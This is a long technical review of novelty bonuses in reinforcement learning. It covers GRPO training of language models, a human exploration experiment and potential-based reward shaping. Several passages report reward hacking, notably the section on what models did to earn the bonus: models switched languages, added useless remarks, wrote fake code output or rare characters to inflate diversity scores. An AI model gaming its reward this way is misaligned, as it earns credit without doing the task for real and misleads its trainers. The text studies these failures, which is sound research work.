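The filter replaces one imperfect measure of usefulness with another. A novelty score fails when useless things are new, and a language model's judgement might also fail when useless things sound interesting. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it. For example, a task generator trained to produce tasks that the language model rates highly might learn to produce ones that people find dull.

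How soon this happens depends on how strongly the system optimises. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score on a proxy usually goes with real quality early in training, but stops doing so when training reaches outputs unlike those used to build the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between proxy and quality widens as optimisation pressure increases. This pressure is weak in OMNI, because neither the agent nor the language model is rewarded for an "interesting" label. OMNI-EPIC adds a little pressure by discarding proposals that fail the second check.

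An endless search would eventually reach tasks unlike any in the model's training data, even under weak pressure. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the model's judgement could still generalise well to those tasks if the model can consult a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this for future research.

The tests so far were also fairly easy for the judge. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues chose which tasks counted as interesting, and found that the language model did almost as well as an ideal judge they had designed. It also recognised other kinds of boring tasks that a person would have little trouble spotting, such as "gather wood" when the agent could already "collect wood".

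Mathematics offers a harder test, because most true statements interest no one. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) criticises exploring agents that rely on a language model's judgement of what is interesting without comparing it with what people select. It cites studies that have compared people's and models' judgements in mathematics. Without such a comparison for an agent's own tasks, a filter might discard tasks that people would have chosen without anyone noticing.

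Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing, as future work, to keep correcting the model that judges which tasks are interesting. People would rate some of the tasks the model had labeled interesting, and the researchers would retrain it on those ratings as often as necessary. People would have to keep rating tasks for as long as the search continued, including tasks whose value might become clear only much later.

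## Language models rewarded for producing something different

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them questions with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and receives a reward of 1 if a program marks the answer correct and 0 if not. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups added bonuses to this training for novel or varied responses.

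### Why training narrows the answers

Most of these groups start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. The advantage of a response with reward r is

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore strengthens solutions that the model already finds some of the time, but gives it no reason to look for others.

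Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen responses are wrong. With one correct response out of eight, pass@1 is 1/8 and pass@4 is 1/2.

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time, and training makes it always right on the first and always wrong on the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%.

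In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found such narrowing even on the training questions. For two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, they compared all the responses the model wrote during training with the same number from the original model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer in total than the original. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions had produced no reward, so the researchers conclude that the narrowing spread from the questions the model had solved.

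A high pass@k doesn't prove good reasoning. The answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed 256 different numbers would include the right one about a quarter of the time.

### Every long response is new

If a response has 50 places where either of two phrasings would do, it has 2⁵⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁵, with the same content. If the bonus depends on how many times each whole text has appeared, almost every version would count as new, so the model could keep earning the full bonus by rewording the same response.

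For example, a model might write these three responses when asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 100:

1. Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. That makes 50 pairs of 101, or 5,050.
2. The first and last numbers add up to 101, as do the second and second-to-last. There are 50 such sums, giving 5,050.
3. Since (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, adding this up for n from 1 to 100 gives 101² − 1 = 2S + 100, so S = 5,050.

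The second response rewords the first, while the third uses a different method. All three are new strings, so they receive the same bonus.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so giving every response the same bonus has no effect. A novelty bonus based on counts of whole texts would therefore do nothing when every text is new. A novelty measure does harm when it gives some responses a larger bonus for superficial reasons. If it rewards rare phrases, for instance, training makes odd wording more common.

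### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only final answers. Even with many samples, the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus is the usual 1/√N, capped at 1, where N is how many times the model has given that answer to that question during training. They add it to the advantage with a weight of 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. In the example, all three responses end in 5,050, so neither the rewording nor the new method earns anything extra.

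This plain count helped the models solve more training questions, but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. The researchers suspect that it made the models repeat wrong answers too often. The 1/√N formula suits noisy rewards. Here a single check shows whether an answer is wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.71 at a count of two.

They therefore tried subtracting a constant b₀ from the bonus. With b₀ = 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its count reaches four and a penalty once the count is higher. For the easier of two training sets they used b₀ = 1, so the signal was never positive and could only discourage repetition. They left the signal out when every response in a group was correct, since it would have penalised the model for answering correctly. Another version penalises each response according to how many others in the current group give the same answer, regardless of earlier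 counts.

The table shows the average results, in percent, at the end of training on the harder set. The tests were four sets of competition problems, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Bonus | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
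| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Subtracting a constant gave the best single responses, and penalising repeats gave the best pass@32. However, part of the benefit came from slowing the decline in performance that long training caused. At the best point in training, Llama's pass@32 was 47.4 without a bonus and 44.8 with the constant subtracted.

Exploration can be hard even when there are few possible answers. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which K reasoning texts lead to only m different answers. They measure the learner's expected loss over T attempts, compared with always choosing the best answer. If trying one text reveals nothing about the others, then in the worst case this loss grows in proportion to the smaller of T and K. If seeing an answer once lets the learner recognise every text that leads to it, the loss is at most proportional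 to √(mT log T), however many texts there are. A real model probably falls between these two cases.

The method also needs questions with short answers that a program can compare. It could not be used directly for essays or stories.

### Novelty inside the model

When a language model processes a text, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) averages these lists over a whole response to get a feature vector h. It then reduces h to fewer dimensions, subtracts the average vector for the group of responses, and applies the elliptical bonus that E3B uses in games. Here the matrix C is computed from all the responses in the group, including the one being scored. The method adds the bonus to the reward with a weight of 0.01.

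Suppose the two pairing responses in the example had the features (1, 0) and the response with squares had (0, 1). With E3B's constant λ set to 1, the bonuses before weighting would be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.38, so the response with the new method would get about four times the bonus of either rewording of the pairing method. Real features also reflect wording, so the difference would be less clear.

The researchers first tested the features without any training. They had models write thousands of responses to each question and used the bonus to pick a varied selection for checking. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking at least 50% more efficient than picking at random on four of five tasks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their features were less informative.

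The method also failed when the researchers made the model choose its words more randomly. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel to the model but are no more likely to be correct. If so, incoherent text would play the same role as static on a television.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus needed 80 responses per question on AIME 2024 to match the pass@256 of the same model trained with plain GRPO. An existing method that favours unlikely correct responses did slightly better than the bonus on the same test with fewer than 64 responses per question.

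Tuyls and colleagues gave no bonus when all the responses to a question were wrong, because giving one hurt performance. GRPO may partly explain this. When all the responses earn the same reward, only the bonus distinguishes them, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes even a tiny difference large. Training then rewards only variety. But without the bonus, the model has no incentive to explore on the hardest questions.

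They also recalculate C for each group and keep no record of earlier groups. As with any episodic bonus, a model could therefore earn the same bonus repeatedly by writing the same varied set of responses each time.

### Counting steps with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a language model has reached similar points in its reasoning. Its method, MERCI, trains a network to predict coin flips. Each time the model reaches a state, MERCI labels that state with 20 new flips, recorded as +1 or −1. The network cannot predict random flips, so its best output is the average label for that state. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1 and its square is 1. After N visits, the expected square is 1/N, because the flips partly cancel. The mean of the 20 squared outputs therefore estimates 1/N. The network takes the language model's internal features as input,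 so similar texts share their counts.

For a response of l tokens, the bonus is

B = √[(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + …)/l],

where the sum includes only tokens that pass a set of filters. MERCI then compares B with the rest of the group, sets below-average values to zero, and calls the result E. The new advantage is

A′ = min(A + wE, A + α|A|),

where w is a weight and α is between 0 and 1. The second term limits what novelty can do. A correct response can gain at most a fraction α of its original advantage, and a wrong response keeps a negative advantage however novel it is. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, A is zero and the bonus has no effect.

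Adding MERCI to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single-response accuracy on six mathematics tests from 40.5% to 42.2%. The average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the test, rose from 65.8% to 67.4%. The largest increase, from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025, is a difference of only three of that test's 30 problems.

On Spider, a test of writing database queries, GRPO cut the pass@16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 94.6% to 82.9%, and MERCI brought it back only to 85.6%, so most of the narrowing remained. The bonus did raise the accuracy of the model's single most likely response from 74.7% to 78.0%.

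*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses pseudo-counts to choose which responses to train on. It averages the pseudo-counts of the steps in each response and keeps the responses with the lowest averages. Novelty affects which responses the model learns from but is not added to its reward.

### Multiplying diversity by quality

If a designer adds a bonus to the reward, a response can earn it without being any good. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two instead. Their method, DARLING, uses the reward

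quality × diversity,

where diversity is the share of the other responses in the group that differ in meaning, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A trained classifier decides whether two responses mean the same thing. In the example, each pairing response differs from one of the two others and has a diversity of 1/2, while the response with squares has a diversity of 1.

Suppose five of eight responses are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses another method, and two are wrong in different ways. Each of the five differs from three of the seven others and earns 3/7, or 0.43. The correct response that uses the other method earns 1, and the wrong ones earn 0, however unusual they are.

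Li and colleagues first tested DARLING on everyday requests, using a second model to score quality. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's responses to a prompt differ in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 before this training, 2.08 after training with GRPO, and 5.49 after training with DARLING. DARLING also scored higher on quality, with a win rate of 55.2% on the AlpacaEval test, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

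In competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 26.9% pass@1 when trained with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter version, DARLING's gains over GRPO were 1.9 percentage points in pass@1 and 10.2 in pass@128.

The classifier seems to matter more than multiplying quality by diversity. When the researchers put the two on the same scale and added them instead, in the test on everyday requests, the AlpacaEval score was 53.2% and the number of distinct responses was 5.23, both close to DARLING's results. When they kept the multiplication but replaced the classifier with a measure of wording, the number of distinct responses fell to 3.59. They chose multiplication partly because the designer doesn't have to set a weight.

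Later methods also limit the bonus to correct responses. *ExTra* (2026) compares each response with earlier responses to the same question and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct responses containing tokens to which a fixed copy of the model assigns low probability. Because the copy never changes, an odd phrase keeps its low probability however often the model being trained writes it. But the method compares each response only with other correct ones in its group, so the bonus for the phrase would disappear once all of them contained it. In the paper's small pilot tests, variants that rewarded uncertainty in the model's choice of tokens did worse than training without a bonus.

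### What models have done to earn the bonus

Li and colleagues observed a clear case of exploitation when they replaced the classifier with a measure of wording. The measure was the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. All three responses in the example would score the maximum of 1 because they have no four-word sequences in common.

In mathematics, the model often raised its score by switching to another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Multiplying the diversity reward by quality did not prevent this, because although a wrong response earned nothing, a correct one could still earn more by including useless text. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% without the diversity reward, although pass@128 rose by about one point.

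The evidence from MERCI is less direct. Before the main training, the researchers found that their network treated new lines of reasoning as novel, but also Python code and its supposed output, although the model could not run code. One of MERCI's filters therefore removes the bonus for code, meaningless repetition and rare characters written "solely to chase the bonus". This wording suggests that the researchers saw the model do this during training, but they do not report how often in the main text.

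Song and colleagues did not report any exploitation, but they took a precaution against it. A model rewarded for new answers could keep the same reasoning and end with a different wrong number every time, because there are infinitely many numbers. To prevent this, they let the training update change how the model reasons but not how it writes the final answer for given reasoning. They also note that, in principle, a model rewarded for answers that were rare in the past could give the same rare answer eight times in a group, and one penalised only for repeats within a group could cycle through the same eight wrong answers forever.

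*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every term a designer adds to the reward gives the model something new to exploit. This applies to DARLING's classifier, which Li and colleagues trained, for mathematics, on another language model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. During long training, a model might find rewordings that the classifier mistakes for new ideas, though Li and colleagues report exploitation only of the four-word measure.

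## People searching an environment with a useless, ever-changing region

Psychological research helped inspire the bonuses that designers give to artificial agents, so people might share some of the agents' weaknesses. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether people searching for money would linger in a large random region without reward.

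### A short path and fifty useless images

Each state in the task was an image on a computer screen with three grey disks below it. Clicking a disk usually brought up another image. Six images formed a path to a reward. On each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap images, from which the only way out was back to the start of the path.

The third disk usually left the image unchanged, but on the fourth image it led to one of 50 images outside the path, chosen at random. These 50 images were the useless region. On each of them, two disks led to another random image in the region, and the remaining disk always led back to the path. It stayed in the same position so that nobody would get lost.

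Participants had to find a goal image five times, starting each time at the first or second image of the path. A person who knew the way needed at most six clicks. The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and showed them the images. They did not say how many other images there were or how to get from one to another, and they explicitly left open whether clicks would have random results.

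Everyone found the same goal every time, because the last click on the path led to one of the other two goals only about once in 100 million attempts. The researchers had assigned the values at random, so this goal was worth 2 francs to some participants, 3 to others and 4 to the rest. After the first episode, the 2-franc group had good reason to hope for a better goal, while the 4-franc group knew there was none. The researchers call this expectation of finding something better "reward optimism".

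### How long people kept exploring

The researchers recruited 63 people through a Swiss university's website and analysed the results of 57. The 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups had 21, 19 and 17 members. In the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. Between the first and second halves of the episode, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about as much.

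In the four later episodes, people could return to the known goal or search for a better one. The more the known goal was worth, the less they searched. Its value correlated at about −0.5 with both the number of clicks and the share of time in the region. Some people in the 4-franc group kept exploring the region even though they could not earn more by doing so.

The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second, with no clear sign of giving up. The researchers interpret this as persistent exploration. The evidence is modest because it comes from only 21 people and the confidence interval for the trend (a correlation between −0.20 and 0.37) includes a slight decline.

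Most people seem to have known the way to the goal. At the end, the researchers gave them pictures of the path and trap images, one image from the region and one unfamiliar image, and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link along the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The preprint, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), had described this as "a large majority". About 28% linked the fourth image to the one from the region. Half of these people had never seen that particular transition, so they had apparently understood how the region worked.

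However, the drawings show what people knew at the end, not during the earlier episodes. The 4-franc group also drew the least accurate maps on average, so some of its members may have been looking for the way back.

The researchers excluded two people who did not finish and four who made more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later episodes. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. The researchers interpreted the extra clicks as a sign of inattention, but someone unusually drawn to the region would also have clicked far more than average, so the analysis may leave out the clearest cases of that attraction.

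### Novelty, surprise and information gain

To find out what attracted people to the region, the researchers compared models with three different intrinsic rewards:

- **Novelty** is −log p(x), where p(x) is the share of all visits so far that went to image x.
- **Surprise** is −log p(x | previous image, disk), where the probability is the agent's estimate of how likely that disk was to lead to x.
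- **Information gain** measures how much the new observation changes those estimates.

Suppose an agent has learned how the environment works. It has spent half its time in the region, spread evenly over the 50 images, and the other half spread evenly over the six images of the path. It would then receive roughly these rewards:

| Intrinsic reward | Moving to another image in the region | Moving one step along the path |
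|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Surprise | 3.9 | 0 |
| Information gain | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

As with a noisy TV, an agent seeking surprise keeps returning to the region, while one seeking information gain loses interest. An agent seeking novelty also keeps returning, because the region shows so many images that each one remains relatively rare.

This measure of novelty depends on an image's share of the visits, so it stays the same if every count doubles, whereas a bonus of β/√N shrinks. Fifty images can therefore keep attracting this agent long after a standard count-based bonus would have faded. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other measures of how rarely a state occurs. But they group classical bonuses such as Strehl and Littman's with information gain, because those bonuses vanish with experience.

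Each model had two learning systems, one for money and one for the intrinsic reward. Both systems combined habits with planning on a learned map. The probability of choosing action a in state x was proportional to

exp[w₁Q₁(x,a) + w₂Q₂(x,a)],

where Q₁ is the money the agent expects to earn later, Q₂ is the intrinsic reward it expects, and w₁ and w₂ set their influence. These weights could change after the first episode and differ between the three groups, which allowed the models to represent reward optimism. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with high expectations of actions it had not tried.

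The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. The novelty model was by far the most probable explanation for most participants, followed by information gain. The novelty model also came first in each of the three groups. It predicted more than 40% of choices in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing.

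The researchers also simulated participants with each fitted model and compared the results with the human data on 43 statistics (44 in the preprint), such as the time spent in the region. The novelty model was the most accurate overall, but the surprise and information-gain models also reproduced several of the patterns.

The novelty model did best of the four, but this doesn't show that people compute novelty. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe their models more as tools for summarising data than as theories of how people think. The preprint called novelty "the dominant drive" of exploration in the experiment, but the published version calls it a candidate.

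The importance of novelty may also depend on the task. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), the same group found that novelty best explained people's choices in an earlier search task. They argued that seeking novelty is natural when people know that a reward exists but not how to reach it, whereas seeking uncertainty may be better for mapping an environment accurately. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people explored freely among environments with learnable but noisy sequences. They were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more learning progress, and both novelty and the progress they expected to make influenced where they went next.

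### Reasons to keep searching

For the 2-franc group, finding the best goal would have added 2 francs to the payment for each remaining episode, while extra clicks took only time. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was rational for this group to keep searching, but they object to how the group searched, because people could in theory have worked out the structure of the region and spent less time there in later episodes.

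The region was still a sensible place to look. The path and traps had only 24 disks, and nearly all of them always did the same thing, so a participant could soon rule them out. The region had 100 disks with random results, and any of them might occasionally have led to a better goal. Seeing all 50 images at least once would take about 220 clicks in the region on average, but the median participant made fewer than 100 clicks in an episode.

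This argument does not apply to the 4-franc group, whose members already had the best goal. Exploring further was a mistake if they wanted to earn their money quickly, but it may not have been a mistake if they enjoyed looking at the images, since the task did not penalise slow progress.

The preprint includes another defence that is not in the main text of the published version. To measure novelty, a person only has to keep track of how often each image has appeared. Measuring information gain also requires estimates of where each action leads. Some attraction to useless novelty may therefore be a side effect of saving mental effort.

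But people drew fairly good maps, and the novelty model itself plans with a learned map. If people keep such a map anyway, seeking novelty saves them only the work of calculating how much each observation changes the map.

### When novelty is a good guide

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, start from what curiosity should achieve. They imagine an agent that will meet some of the things around it again and earn a reward each time it responds correctly. Let p be the probability that a particular thing comes up again, and h the number of times the agent has met it so far. The agent's chance of responding correctly is

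c = 1 − e^(−αh),

where α sets how quickly it learns. The value of its knowledge is the sum of p × c over everything it might meet, a simple form of the value of information. The agent should be most curious about whatever would increase this sum fastest. For each thing, the rate of increase is

αpe^(−αh).

If past encounters don't help predict future ones, p is the same for everything. The rate is then highest when h is zero, so the agent should prefer new things. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, with p proportional to h, the rate is proportional to he^(−αh). This is highest when h = 1/α, where the agent has a 63% chance of responding correctly. The agent should then prefer things it partly knows, because completely new ones are unlikely to come up again.

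For example, someone in San Francisco usually has little reason to be curious about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, but would have more reason after accepting a job there.

Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and could then wait ten seconds to see the correct one. Afterward, they answered ten of the questions for a small payment. Some knew that these would mostly be questions they had felt confident about, and others knew that the questions would be chosen at random. The analysis covered 253 people.

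When the test questions were chosen at random, people most often looked up the answers they felt least sure of. They were about 27 percentage points less likely to look up an answer when they had full confidence than when they had none. When the test favoured questions they had felt confident about, they most often looked up answers they were moderately sure of.

A second experiment more directly varied how useful it was to practise each game. People had 30 guesses to practise three games, one of which would later earn them a bonus. When each game was equally likely to come up, they spent about 14 guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hard one. When the hard game had an 80% chance of coming up, they spent about 9 guesses on the medium game and 16 on the hard one.

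On this account, a television channel that will never matter has p = 0, so an agent that knew this would not be curious about it, however new it was. If exactly one of n channels will matter, and all are equally likely, the agent should start with channels it hasn't seen, as a novelty bonus would make it do. But learning about one channel adds at most 1/n to the value of its knowledge, a gain that approaches zero as n grows. Novelty can therefore be a good way to choose between channels even when it is a poor way to decide whether to watch at all. Dubey and Griffiths' model does not cover the decision whether to watch, because their agent only explores.

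People also have to estimate p, and may get it wrong. Dubey and Griffiths suggest that detective shows attract viewers because knowing who committed a murder would be very useful if the victim were someone they knew. The 2-franc group may similarly have overestimated the chance that the random region led to a better goal, which would be understandable given what the researchers had told them.

### Fifty images and an endless supply

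The random region resembles a noisy TV more than an infinite one. After 100 clicks there, a person would have seen about 44 of the 50 images on average, so most further clicks would bring up familiar ones. With an endless supply of new images, people might stay longer, or they might leave sooner if they came to treat all the images as a single useless category.

The experiment cannot settle this because it always used the same number of images. Savinov and colleagues varied the number of photographs on the television in their tests of artificial agents, and a similar test with people could compare 50 images with 5,000. Another version could show the images in a fixed order to separate the effect of novelty from that of randomness.

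All 57 people in the analysis left the region and reached the goal in every episode, so the experiment also does not show that novelty can keep people there forever. But the preprint reports that some simulated agents never left. The researchers stopped them after 3,000 actions in an episode and excluded them from the comparison with people.

Modirshanechi and colleagues write that researchers have long believed people are not prone to the noisy TV problem. They suggest their result differs because participants could act, as if changing channels, instead of passively watching static. They compare the 4-franc group to social media users who keep scrolling for new videos despite having more rewarding things to do. A feed comes much closer to an endless supply than 50 images do, but its videos can also be entertaining or useful, so scrolling alone does not show that people are attracted to useless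 novelty.

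## Limiting the total reward for novelty

Most of the remedies described so far change what counts as new. Lidayan and colleagues instead change how the agent receives the bonus, so that most of it cancels out over time. They prove one theorem about an agent's whole lifetime and another about single episodes. Only the first holds when the environment contains an infinite TV.

### Bonuses that cancel

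Bonuses for progress can go wrong even when they don't reward novelty. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier agent that was rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for approaching the goal without reaching it. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, so that it touched the ball repeatedly.

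Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a safer one, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns

γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent goes round a loop of three states with potentials 2, 3 and 4. The moves earn 0.97, 0.96 and −2.02. After discounting, they add up to −0.06, so going round the loop does not pay. For any three moves, the sum is

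(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) = γ³φ₃ − φ₀.

The potentials φ₁ and φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps, the sum is γᵀφ_T − φ₀. If φ is bounded, γᵀφ_T shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total approaches −φ₀ whatever the agent does. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Apart from rescaling the true reward, no other change to the rewards for moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

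A bonus that cancels can still help an agent learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a bonus has the same effect on learning as using φ(s) as the initial estimate of each state's value. The agent begins with a useful guess, which experience can correct.

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺφ(end) remains, which depends on where the agent finishes. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the usual fix, which sets the potential φ to zero at the last step.

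### A potential that depends on experience

The potential of the current state does not reflect what the agent has learned elsewhere. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let φ depend on the agent's whole history h since training began. The bonus at step t is

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

For example, φ could be the number of distinct states the agent has visited. If γ = 0.99 and the agent has visited 40 states, the reward for entering a new state is 0.99 × 41 − 40 = 0.59, and the reward for entering a familiar one is 0.99 × 40 − 40 = −0.40. The difference is 0.99 however many states the agent has visited. Unlike a potential that depends only on the current state, this one does not fall when the agent leaves a newly discovered state.

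Lidayan and colleagues argue that a designer can convert almost any bonus into this form by using the quantity the bonus measures, such as the agent's certainty about its environment, as φ.

### The lifetime theorem

The first theorem compares whole learning algorithms, including how they explore. An algorithm's lifetime return is the discounted sum of all its rewards from the first step of learning, averaged over the environments it might face. If G is the true lifetime return and G′ is the return with the bonus, then

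E[G′] = E[G] − φ(h₀),

where h₀ is the starting history. The last term is the same for every algorithm, so whichever has the highest return with the bonus also has the highest true return. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse. For any bonus that is not of this form, they can construct an environment in which the bonus favours the wrong algorithm.

The proof drops the remainder γᵀφ(h_T) without stating when it shrinks to zero. This needs checking for an infinite TV, because the number of distinct states then has no upper limit. The count rises by at most 1 per step, so the remainder still shrinks to zero and the theorem holds. With γ = 0.99, T × γᵀ is 37 after 100 steps, 0.04 after 1,000 and about 0.000004 after 2,000. The theorem could fail if φ grew by about 1% or more at every step forever, because that growth would offset the discounting.

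The cancellation also holds for each channel separately. A new channel earns the agent 0.99 immediately, but raises the count by 1, which lowers the bonus at every later step by 0.01. After discounting, those losses add up to 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.99, so the channel adds nothing to the agent's total discounted reward over its lifetime.

### The episode theorem

Ordinary training optimizes a policy for its return in a single episode. The agent receives the reward for a new channel in the current episode, but many of the later losses fall in future episodes, where the agent treats them as unavoidable. The lifetime theorem therefore does not apply to this kind of agent.

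For episodes, Lidayan and colleagues add two conditions. The potential must have an upper limit, and it must never decrease during training. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return, and π′ₜ the policy with the highest return including the bonus at training step t. The theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, for all t > H,

E[G under π′ₜ] > E[G under π*] − ε.

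Here G is the true return of one episode. The amount by which the bonus can mislead the agent eventually becomes as small as we like.

The proof starts from the sum of the bonuses over an episode of N steps:

shaped return = true return − φ(start) + γᴺφ(end).

It then compares the agent's policy A with any other policy B:

1. Both policies start from the same history, so φ(start) is the same for both.
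2. The bonus can therefore favour A only by γᴺ times the difference between its φ(end) and B's.
3. Since φ never decreases, B's φ(end) is at least φ(start).
4. Since φ also has an upper limit, it must eventually level off. After some step H, an episode under the agent's own policy raises it by less than ε.
5. From then on, the bonus favours A by less than γᴺε, which is at most ε.

Suppose φ starts at 0 and cannot exceed 10. At most 100 episodes can then raise it by 0.1 or more. But the theorem doesn't restrict when those episodes occur, so one of them could come after a million episodes in which little changed.

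The result applies only when the agent's policy maximises the shaped return. An agent that never turns on a television may have a constant φ, even though watching would still raise it. The theorem ensures only that the agent cannot keep gaining from watching forever, and does not rule out watching in advance.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, the designer has to add the bonuses for the missing steps when it ends, as if the agent had stood still with its history unchanged.

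### What an infinite TV does to the guarantee

Lidayan and colleagues do not apply their theorem to the infinite TV, but the formula makes this easy to do. Suppose φ is the number of distinct states visited, and the agent watches a new channel at each of the N steps in an episode. This raises φ by N. Compared with a policy that visits only familiar states, watching increases the shaped return by

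γᴺN.

With γ = 0.99 and N = 50, this is 0.605 × 50, or about 30. The next episode starts with a higher count, but the agent can add another 50 channels and gain 30 again. Because φ has no upper limit, it never levels off, so step 4 of the proof fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

In the earlier example, the agent earned 0.05 per new state and a familiar route led to a goal worth 0.82. The table applies the same weight to the potential:

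| Steps per episode | Extra return from watching, φ = number of states | Extra return, φ = 0.05 × number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.3 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 1.83 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

In episodes of 50 or 100 steps, the agent still prefers the television to the goal. An ordinary bonus of 0.05 for each new channel would make the television worth 1.97 over 50 steps, and the new form reduces that value by only about a quarter.

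Longer episodes protect the agent better, because the leftover potential arrives so late that discounting removes most of it. The agent may still turn to the television near the end of an episode, but this hardly affects its return measured from the start.

The designer can restore the guarantee by capping the potential φ, for example at 1,000 states. Watching television can then raise φ at most 1,000 times. But an agent that watches 50 new channels per episode reaches the cap after 20 episodes. If it has not explored the maze by then, it gets no extra reward for exploring it and has to find the goal by chance.

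A higher cap leaves more reward for the maze, but also more for the television. With a cap of a million states, the agent could spend 20,000 episodes watching the television. Separate caps for the television and the maze would avoid this trade-off, but the designer would need to know in advance which states belong to the television.

With a weight of 0.05, the bonus is −0.5 at every step once φ reaches a cap of 1,000. This doesn't affect the agent's choices if all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, the agent can avoid the remaining penalties by running into a deadly trap, unless the designer applies them when the episode ends.

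### A repair for the noisy TV

To fix the noisy TV problem, Lidayan and colleagues replace Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus with two potentials, rather than capping a count of states. The first measures how unfamiliar the current state is, using the error of a network that stays fixed during an episode. The second is the best accuracy the agent has reached so far in its predictions on a fixed set of transitions. This accuracy has an upper limit because no prediction can be better than perfect.

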